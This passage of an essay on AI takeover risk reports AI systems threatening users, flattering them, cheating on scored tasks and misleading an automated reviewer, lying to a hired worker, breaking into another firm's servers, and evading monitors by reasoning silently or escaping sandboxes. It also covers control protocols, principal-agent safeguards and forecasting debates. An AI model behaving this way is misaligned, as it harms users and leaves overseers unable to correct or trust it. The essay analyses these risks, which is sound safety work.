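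The Tlaxcalans saw the war as a chance to destroy an oppressive neighbour with foreign help, and many historians now treat it as partly a war between Mexican peoples. Their role makes the Spanish achievement less astonishing but the precedent more worrying. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, after which the advisers turn out to be in charge. A government that gave an AI system control of its forces to defeat a rival would be making a bargain much like the Tlaxcalans'.

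The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in a discussion with readers of Understanding AI, doubts that a rogue AI could build an army. Even with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, it would need factories. Local officials would ask what the factories were for, recruits would become suspicious, and a government would notice deliveries to a deserted island. This is persuasive about a secret robot army, but Cortés recruited nearly all his soldiers from people who knew he was there and thought he was on their side. Lee's recommendation to keep AI away from weapons and vital infrastructure addresses the danger from an AI that people trust better than his point about factories does.

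#### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he picked his cases to suit the argument. After reading about Cortés and Pizarro, he predicted he would find a similar conqueror from the same period, and then found Albuquerque. He also says the conquistadors had few failures, which overstates their success. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528, and only four of the expedition's men reached Mexico. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to kidnap and no capital whose loss would end the war, learned to fight on horseback and held off the Spaniards for more than two centuries.

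The record therefore shows that a small force can sometimes take over a large society, but not that it usually can. Kokotajlo claims no more than that, and says the cases do not prove anything about AI. The contrast between the Incas and the Mapuche suggests that societies are safer when no single person or system controls everything. Manco Inca's victories suggest that people can learn to beat a stronger opponent, but that they may learn too late if the opponent succeeds at its first critical attempt.

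### Hired experts

Economists call a person who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent. The principal–agent problem arises when the agent knows things the principal does not and wants something different. For example, a patient cannot easily tell whether an operation is necessary, and the surgeon may earn more by operating. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

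People contain the problem by making dishonesty a bad bet. An agent who cares only about money will stay honest if

*G* < *p* × *F*,

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *p* the chance that someone catches the agent, and *F* what the agent then loses. If a financial adviser could steal $200,000 and auditors would catch one thief in five, the adviser must stand to lose more than $1 million in fines, future income and reputation. The client does not have to understand finance as well as the adviser does.

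The record with armed experts is worse. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Generals who seize power may gain control of the courts that would have punished them, so a successful coup pushes *p* towards zero, while *G* is enormous. Stable democracies have kept control of their armies for long periods, but besides the fear of prison they rely on divided commands, control of the budget and soldiers who would refuse an illegal order.

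#### What economists know about very capable agents

The economist Robin Hanson used this literature to argue against fears of an AI takeover in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He was responding to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had described AI systems gradually gaining influence until people can no longer recover control. Hanson objected that economists have studied agents for decades without finding that more capable agents ruin their employers. In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, Stuart Armstrong replied that agents do betray the people they act for when they can get away with it. Hanson's evidence therefore depends on institutions that can detect and punish betrayal, and Armstrong thought people could not count on these against powerful AI.

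In *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed that literature and found that it gives little support to either side. Economists measure the cost of delegation by "agency rents", the extra benefits that agents obtain because nobody can monitor them perfectly. The theory predicts the size of these rents, but not how agents will use them. Christiano's scenario does not require unusually large rents, because AI systems could collect ordinary ones for years and later use the accumulated influence against people.

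Economists have also rarely modelled agents more intelligent than their principals. After an extensive search that included asking specialists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Most models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they cannot be used to show that accidents caused by unforeseen actions are unlikely. Many of the feared AI accidents are of this kind. For example, an AI system might reverse ocean acidification with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

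Hanson answered in the discussion that real employers are often unaware of what their agents might do, so economists would have good reason to model that unawareness if it mattered. Carlier and Davidson said the economists they consulted saw little to learn from such models, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. They also warned that small changes in the assumptions greatly change the results, so applying any finding to AI is risky. They suggested studying security instead, including cases in which guards killed their king. Rome's Praetorian Guard, for example, murdered the emperor Pertinax in 193 and sold the throne to the highest bidder.

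### Safeguards that depend on human limits

A second opinion protects patients because another surgeon usually has no reason to cover for the first. Copies of one AI model with the same hidden aim would not provide this protection, just as two copies of a bug-finding model would miss the same bugs. Carlier and Davidson note that copying also has an advantage, because cheap copies compete with one another, which reduces what any agent can extract. This competition helps with overcharging and idleness, but not if the copies all pursue the same outcome, regardless of which of them brings it about.

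Large human conspiracies tend to fail because any member may talk. If each conspirator independently has a 99% chance of staying silent, a secret shared by 100 people survives with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and one shared by 1,000 people has almost no chance. A thousand identical copies of an AI would not decide independently whether to betray a secret. Developers can restore part of this protection by giving the copies different information or training some of them to report the others, since the copies might then act differently. Even so, disunity among the AIs may not prevent a takeover, since Cortés and Pizarro both fought other Spaniards in the middle of their conquests and still succeeded.

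Reputation restrains people who have long careers ahead of them. A lawyer of 35 who cheats one client may lose thirty years of income. An AI model that expects its developer to replace it within months has little future business to protect, and a patient misaligned system would behave well until it no longer needed a good reputation. But the company that sells the system has a long future, so concern for its reputation can still make it careful about faults it knows of.

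Courts can fine or imprison experts. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) use the principal–agent framework to analyse who might be liable when people delegate work to AI agents. Developers can shut down or retrain an AI system far more easily than a state can imprison a surgeon. But the prospect of shutdown or retraining deters only a system that wants to avoid it, and such a system also has a reason to stop people from carrying it out. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the instructions people give AI with contracts, which can never cover every situation. Human employees fill many of the gaps with a shared sense of what is reasonable, which an AI system would have to learn.

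Death limits how long any ruler can hold power, a safeguard that nobody designed. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years after the civil war, until he died in November 1975. About three years later, Spaniards approved a democratic constitution. An AI system that took power and could keep copying itself would have no natural lifespan, so people would not get the same chance to change how they are governed.

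Auditing depends least on human limits. Checking work is often easier than doing it. A client can test whether a bridge bears its load without being able to design one, and a simple program can verify each step of a formal proof written by a far better mathematician. Auditors can also put the same AI system through the same situation a thousand times, which they could never do with a surgeon. Auditing is much harder when advice takes years to show results or when a plan is too complicated for the auditors to follow.

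### Matching the comparison to the system

An AI system that writes code or drafts contracts is comparable to a hired expert if it has only the access its task requires and people can check its work. It may be better at the job than its employer and still be easy to fire. If it were misaligned, it could do the kind of harm a dishonest accountant does, and rivals, audits and liability for its maker could contain most of the damage.

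The conquests are more relevant to AI systems that run as many copies and handle money, persuade people and advise rival governments or companies. If such systems were misaligned and people competed to give them authority, they could be dangerous without being superintelligent. People would still have greater numbers and physical control, as the Aztecs and their neighbours together did, and could use both if they cooperated.

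The fate of the mammoths is a serious comparison only for a superintelligence whose plans people could neither understand nor resist. Auditing and the other safeguards would then fail, and nearly everything would depend on whether training had given the system aims that people could accept. The chance to shape those aims would be people's only advantage over the mammoths, which had no influence over what humans wanted.

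If an AI system behaved well as a hired expert, that would be weak evidence of how it or its successors would behave with more power. The Spaniards broke their treaties with the Tlaxcalans only after the two had fought side by side for almost two years and won.

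## AI systems so far: faults corrected and oversight under strain

The closest precedent for dangerous AI is the AI that people already use. Its developers have corrected some embarrassing faults within days, and AI systems now help with the repairs. But the newest models are harder to monitor than earlier ones, and most of the laws that would let outsiders check them have not taken effect yet.

### Bing's threats

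Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and released it to a limited number of people. Within a week, some of them reported that it had threatened them. Stratechery (2023) reproduced a 14 February post by Marvin von Hagen, who had published the chatbot's confidential rules. The chatbot had called him a potential threat and said its rules mattered more than not harming him. On 16 February, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and said he was unhappily married.

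In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week, Microsoft blamed long conversations. After 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of what it was answering, and it tended to copy the user's tone. On 17 February, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions and answers. Its president, Brad Smith, told CBS News in *The new world of AI chatbots like ChatGPT* that engineers had fixed the problem "in 24 hours".

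That is about right if one counts from Roose's column, but a user had complained earlier. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that a chatbot named Sydney had become rude and told him nobody would believe him if he reported it. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were genuine, but Microsoft acknowledged that it had begun testing an earlier version of Sydney in India in late 2020. Counting from Gupta's complaint, the fix took 86 days.

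Microsoft's chief technology officer said that such faults would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Gupta's complaint partly supports that claim, since an ordinary user found the fault. But the complaint also shows that the company could have known about the fault before launch.

Limiting the length of conversations, like lowering the pressure in a boiler, made the failure less likely without removing its cause. Microsoft raised the limit in stages as it improved the chatbot, reaching 30 exchanges by June 2023, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). In February 2024 the company was again investigating disturbing replies, this time from the chatbot's successor, Copilot (Davalos and Bass, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, 2024). Microsoft blamed users who had written prompts to get around its filters, though one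 of them denied using any tricks. A similar fault had therefore returned, but apparently in far fewer conversations.

### ChatGPT's flattery

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then talked to. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them regardless of the facts. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. Users noticed at once and complained publicly.

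According to OpenAI's own account, quoted in Willison (2025), the company changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The correction took about four days from the release. Boeing's airline customers, by comparison, had six years to replace the faulty rudder controls on the 737. An AI company can replace a model on its own servers for hundreds of millions of users in a day, which is an advantage over earlier industries. It cannot do this with a model that people have downloaded to run themselves.

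The fault reached users because the test results looked good. OpenAI had compared the two versions on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update anyway. It has since added a sycophancy test to those requirements.

Sycophancy is harder to get rid of than threats because some customers enjoy it. As with leaded petrol, market pressure is a poor safeguard against a fault that customers like. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced GPT-5 and reported that the share of sycophantic replies in its tests had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. The extreme sycophancy had gone, but many users wanted a milder form and protested at losing the warmer GPT-4o. The company restored it for paying customers within days.

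In both cases ordinary users found the fault, and the developer could change or withdraw the system without resistance from it. Neither case tested whether people can correct a system that hides its faults.

### Agents that repair other models

Developers have become better at correcting some kinds of fault. In December 2025 the UK government published findings from its AI Security Institute, which tests leading models. The institute's experts needed only minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of one model, but several hours for a model from the next generation, about 40 times as long. They could still get around the safety rules of every system they tested.

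AI systems can also do part of the repair work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour and looked at the score. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. The score on each test was the share of the remaining gap that the training had closed:

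(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five tests, so a method scored zero if any one test showed no improvement. The agents never saw the test questions. For each fault, Chen and colleagues also held out another test, which the agents' instructions did not mention.

The best methods reduced all ten faults, did better than the untrained model on every hidden test, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The improvements were partial, and in runs against sycophancy, for example, the agents closed 23% to 29% of the gap.

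The agents also beat 28 experienced safety researchers, who each took one fault from a subset of seven and had up to eight hours to devise a method for it. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. But the comparison is biased towards the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

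In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging for the hope that each generation of AI will help make the next one safe.

The approach depends on a good test for each fault. Chen and colleagues point out that the agents have nothing to work on if a fault is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test. They also expect slower progress on faults that appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, because each trial takes much longer.

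*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways the rest of alignment research, where people cannot easily check the answers, could go wrong. The AI systems doing this research might deliberately sabotage it. They might fail to find a solution, in which case people would at least know that the research had failed. Or, without any sabotage, they might produce research that looks convincing but contains systematic errors that neither they nor people notice. Developers would then release a misaligned model believing they had made it safe.

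Chen and colleagues found that agents in the experiment cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance, though a few tried to mislead an automated reviewer. None of the methods reported in the study came from cheating. But the monitor caught the cheating by reading the agents' written reasoning, and the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

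### What good behaviour proves

80,000 Hours cites the Bing and ChatGPT faults as evidence that developers do not know how to control AI reliably. In a December 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, objected to one-sided use of such evidence. He argued that people who became more worried when they read about Sydney should have become less worried as later chatbots behaved well. He said some critics "want to update hard on failures" but learn nothing from the ways alignment has been easy.

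He is right as a matter of logic. If a fault raises the probability of danger, its absence must lower it, at least a little. How much it lowers it depends on which danger one has in mind. Suppose that three possibilities are equally likely at first. Training may work well. It may be erratic, so that each new model has a 50% chance of misbehaving badly in public. Or it may produce models that behave well until they are powerful enough to gain from misbehaving. Five well-behaved models in a row would be certain in the first and third cases, but in the second the chance would be only 1 in 32. The probabilities change as follows:

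| Possibility | Before | After five well-behaved models |
|---|---|---|
| Training works | 33% | 49% |
| Training is erratic | 33% | 2% |
| Models behave well until they are powerful | 33% | 49% |

The good record makes it considerably more likely that training works, so pessimists who ignore it are making a mistake. But it doesn't help distinguish the first possibility from the third. By the same reasoning, Sydney was poor evidence of a patient, scheming AI, because a patient schemer would not have threatened its users.

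Carlsmith also argues that imperfect training need not lead to disaster. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will have some strange motives, and he expects them to behave oddly in some unfamiliar situations. But a takeover would require them to behave badly in the particular situations that matter, and in a way that gives them power over people. Similarly, an image classifier that mistakes a doctored picture of a gorilla for a school bus may still be reliable on ordinary photographs. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every oddity as a sign of disaster, but it leaves open how often a very capable system would meet the situations that matter, and whether anyone could test it in them beforehand.

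### Models that leave less to read

Overseers need evidence beyond a model's ordinary behaviour to tell whether it is trustworthy or only behaving well for now. One of their best sources has been the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. A second AI system can read this reasoning and a record of the model's actions, and stop the model if something looks wrong.

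AISI warned in May 2026 that this kind of oversight was likely to weaken. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties such oversight depends on were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

Models can now solve much harder problems without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model tested had managed only six-minute problems. If a model can work out a complicated plan this way, it may not leave the evidence that writing out the plan would.

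Recent models are also better at omitting particular things from their written reasoning when researchers ask them to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long texts. The tests measured how well models can do this when asked, and the report has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use.

AISI also told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identified only by a code name, did so in 32%.

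These results are less alarming than they sound. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the model still refused to try in 64% of runs. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The monitor also caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

But the change matters for the argument that a takeover would take many steps, any of which people could notice. Suppose that a system needed five steps to succeed and that its chances of escaping notice at each were independent. At 15% a step, it would get through all five about once in 13,000 tries:

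0.15⁵ ≈ 0.00008.

At 45% a step, it would get through about once in 54:

0.45⁵ ≈ 0.018.

In practice the chances would not be independent. A system that had found a weakness in the monitor could use it at every step, so additional steps would protect people less than calculated.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for the causes. Models that were better at predicting text after their first stage of training could also reason better without writing. Later training through trial and reward could increase a model's control over what it wrote, as could training on text written by other models. The study calls both measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

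AI companies improve text prediction because it makes their models more useful, but the same improvement leaves overseers with less evidence. Earlier industries rarely had this problem. A stronger boiler was no harder to inspect than a weak one, and later airliners carried better flight recorders. AI companies could give up some performance to keep models readable, but a company that did so alone might lose customers to its rivals.

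Overseers can also watch a model's actions or study its internal workings, and the AI systems that act as monitors are improving. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still describes monitors as a core part of safety, because developers cannot guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. It mentions several recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing.

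### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor think control will be manageable because people who work with AI will remain about as capable as AI alone. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they made two predictions that could test this view: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

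They argue that chance limits any forecaster, and that the best people are already close to the limit. The standard measure of accuracy, the Brier score, shows what they mean. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster says *f*, the expected score is

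*p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)².

Only the second term depends on the forecaster's skill. For events with a 30% chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average, and one who always says 40% scores 0.22. A superhuman forecaster therefore has hardly any room to do better.

But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. If an AI system read enough to learn that half of those events really had a 10% chance and the other half 50%, its average score would drop to 0.17. Nobody knows how much of human forecasters' error comes from chance and how much from things they did not have time to read.

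In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares people and AI systems on the same questions, reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters (people with an exceptional record) and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, where lower is better. From the trend, it estimated that models would draw level in about November 2026, with an uncertainty range of late 2025 to early 2028. The questions also covered topics such as weather and share prices. The result fitted Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction at the time, but much stronger models have appeared since, so it is weak evidence about the best forecasters of December 2026. To refute the prediction, AI would have to pull clearly ahead, not just draw level.

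There is stronger evidence against the persuasion prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that most experiments ask people to change an opinion, which requires no sacrifice, or to make a small sacrifice, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, people took a quiz for money while a partner tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet misled more of them than human partners did, even though the humans could earn a bonus for succeeding. The people it misled also earned less. But the human partners were untrained participants, and losing a little money on a quiz is much less serious than betraying one's country or employer.

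An AI system might not need to persuade anyone to act against their own interests. 80,000 Hours describes an AI system that hired an online worker in early 2023 to solve a puzzle meant to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the system claimed to have poor eyesight. The worker lost nothing by helping. Most of Cortés's allies likewise believed they were serving their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could therefore be correct, and AI systems could still find plenty of people to do what they needed.

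### Laws and dismissals

Brad Smith said in 2023 that laws were the only way to avoid "a race to the bottom" in AI, and that he would probably support a regulator like the one for aviation. American states have since passed laws aimed at the largest developers. California's, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and protects employees who raise concerns. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, but the audits don't begin until 2028.

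This is quick by historical standards. More than twenty years passed between the first deadly steamboat explosions and the first federal safety law, and another 14 before Congress passed one that worked. California's law came into force less than three years after Bing's threats. But the models are changing faster than the laws. AISI warned that oversight would weaken and measured the weakening only seven months later, while Illinois's first audits are more than a year away.

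The laws also have weaknesses familiar from earlier regulation. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the threshold. If complying cost more than that, a company that cared only about the fine would be better off breaking the law, even if it was certain to be caught. A published framework consists of a company's own promises. The Illinois audits are closer to the steamboat inspections of 1852, which worked because independent inspectors tested the boilers.

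Governments have made less progress together. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. The proposal is not yet binding. A parliamentary committee had asked in September for a British AI law, but Business Quarter reported that Burnham wanted international principles first.

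Much of what outsiders learn about AI companies depends on those companies' cooperation. After OpenAI's agents broke into another firm's servers in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

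ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts of the firings. OpenAI said that the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and described that communication as part of his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three fear that the firings will discourage other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

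Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. There may be good reasons both for a company to dismiss people who mishandle secrets and for employees to speak frankly to an investigator. Aviation deals with this conflict by having a public body that the airlines do not choose investigate accidents, and by protecting pilots who report mistakes. METR had no such standing, and OpenAI could decide for itself whether its employees had told the investigators too much.

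## How forecasters weigh the historical record

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to argue for eight weeks. Eleven thought AI was very unlikely to destroy humanity this century, and the other eleven thought there was a serious chance it would. Both sides knew the usual precedents, and much of the argument was over which ones to use.

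### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants

The debate grew out of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the institute asked superforecasters and specialists to estimate various dangers to humanity and try to persuade one another. Neither group persuaded the other much about AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%.

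Critics suggested that the two groups had not talked enough or had not understood each other. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with fewer people and more time. Their sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had all put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Everyone debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each person also joined a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

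Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, each side could state the other's best arguments accurately, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the gap. The team later published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

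An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and reasonably prosperous would not count as a catastrophe under this definition. One worried participant lowered their estimate partly because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely. A reader commenting on the institute's summary thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general. The sceptics' 0.12% is therefore an estimate only of catastrophe as defined here, and the chance of a takeover could be considerably higher.

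### Which precedents to use

The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived. One member of the worried group lowered their estimate after learning more about how often such extinctions had happened.

Blake, a sceptic (all the names are aliases), complained that the other side was "gaming out doom-loop scenarios" with little bearing on reality, and gave the year 2000 bug as an example. The example is awkward because programmers spent years fixing that bug. James, another sceptic, made a better argument by comparing humanity to an immune system. He predicted that if an AI did serious harm, "something bad is going to trigger humans to do something about it". Riley, on the worried side, pointed to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the weak response to climate change,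 and said that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems.

The project produced some evidence for James's view. Six of the 11 worried participants lowered their estimates, three because politicians and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 that March. One went from 60% to 30%. This is what one would expect if Schubert is right about sleepwalk bias. However, the three were responding mainly to attention and the prospect of regulation, and nobody yet knew whether the regulation would work.

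James also noticed that his low estimate depended partly on safety researchers having high ones, because worried people work harder on the problem.

In one video call, Wesley, a worried participant, asked Blake to imagine a car whose engine keeps getting more powerful and whose brakes do not work. The driver has steered safely so far, and a forecaster who relied on that record would predict that the driver will stay safe. Blake accepted that the car might well crash, but thought that predicting extinction by 2100 was like predicting a crash within one particular tenth of a mile. He added that the world is too complex to unfold as theories expect, and Wesley asked why all the outcomes they didn't predict would be good.

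Blake's point about timing is a fair objection to anyone who is confident of a date. But Wesley's car example also shows when a good record stops being informative, since safe driving at 30 miles an hour is little evidence of how safely the same person would drive at 150.

The two groups also set up the calculation differently. Sceptics listed the things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while worried participants listed the things that would all have to go right for it to survive. Suppose there are five independent conditions, each 70% likely. The chance that all five hold is

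0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

The chance of catastrophe is 17% if catastrophe requires all five conditions, but 83% if survival requires all five. Humanity has survived many failures of boilers, aircraft and financial markets, which favours the sceptics' assumption that catastrophe requires all five, at least for ordinary technology. The worried group denied that people would get so many second chances with a system much more capable than they are.

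### Closer agreement over a thousand years

When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, the groups moved much closer together. The list included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a scale of 10. These were the median estimates that at least one of them would happen because of AI:

| Period | Sceptics | Worried participants |
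|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Whole period | 30% | 40% |

The columns do not add up because each figure is a separate median.

The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, slightly more than the worried group's 88%. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450, while the median worried participant said 2045. The sceptics' reasons for this delay were that some tasks would still need people, good robots are difficult to build, and organisations take time to adopt anything new. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely.

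If AI progress moved only a quarter of the sceptics' post-2100 risk into this century, their 7.6% estimate for the period would roughly double. Much of their optimism about this century therefore depends on the argument about pace.

Several sceptics did not think their low estimates justified low concern. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," wrote one, called Gus. Another said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. The sceptics' median estimate for a disaster of that size before 2100 was 1%, compared with 32% for the worried group.

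### A test that both sides accepted

The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer together. The best question was whether METR, the evaluator that investigated OpenAI's break-in, or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could plan their own replication effectively, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. Evaluators would have to show this in real conditions or close simulations of them.

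The median sceptic gave a 1% chance of a positive answer, and the median worried participant gave 25%. A positive answer would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. A negative answer would lower the median worried participant's estimate only from 25% to about 23%.

These changes are small partly because an estimate has to equal the average of what it might become, weighted by the chance of each result. A worried participant called Yael gave the positive answer a 31.5% chance, and expected to put the risk of catastrophe at 30.5% after a positive answer and 19.4% after a negative one:

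0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4% ≈ 22.9%,

which was Yael's estimate at the time. By the same rule, someone at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of evidence that would take them to 1%. For one typical pair of opponents, the METR question would remove only about 5% of their disagreement on average.

The question is still open, but the evidence has made a yes more likely. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the best models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, though it thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models and the institute's latest sandbox tests are further evidence for a yes. None of this shows that a model could keep itself running while people tried to shut it down. But the sceptics' 1% estimate now looks too low, even if the answer turns out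 to be no.

### What forecasters got wrong about AI

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute checked the 2022 tournament's short-term predictions. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI benchmark results that actually occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Experts did better, at about 25%, but they also underestimated progress. Superforecasters had expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

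The 2023 participants made a similar mistake. They estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would solve at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic said 20% and the median worried participant 10%. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours.

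That the participants were so wrong about AI's abilities does not mean they must also be wrong about its dangers. They had said in advance how they would react to a mathematical breakthrough. The median worried participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the median sceptic at 0.12%, the same as each group's final median. They disagreed about what more dramatic evidence would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year, ten of the 22 said they would raise their estimate of the risk, while eight said they would lower it, since such growth might show that people could control very powerful AI.

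A simple calculation shows why an error about capabilities may matter little. If a sceptic gives a 90% chance to powerful AI by 2100 and a 0.12% chance to catastrophe, and thinks catastrophe impossible without powerful AI, the chance of catastrophe given powerful AI is

0.12% / 0.9 ≈ 0.13%.

If the sceptic became certain that powerful AI will arrive, their risk estimate would rise from 0.12% to 0.13%. Nearly all their optimism therefore comes from believing that people will cope with powerful AI.

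The error matters more if that belief depends on having time. James said his view would be substantially different if the question were about later centuries, because such systems would take a long time to build and to become dangerous. Anyone who reasons this way should become more worried when AI improves faster than expected. Someone who trusts people to keep control however fast AI improves need not become more worried, but would have to defend that trust without relying on decades of gradual adaptation.

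### Estimates since 2023

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. That wording covers a takeover better than the 2023 debate's definition did. But researchers who were asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI gave a median of 10%. An outcome with one specified cause cannot be more likely than the same outcome from any cause, so many respondents evidently had no settled estimate.

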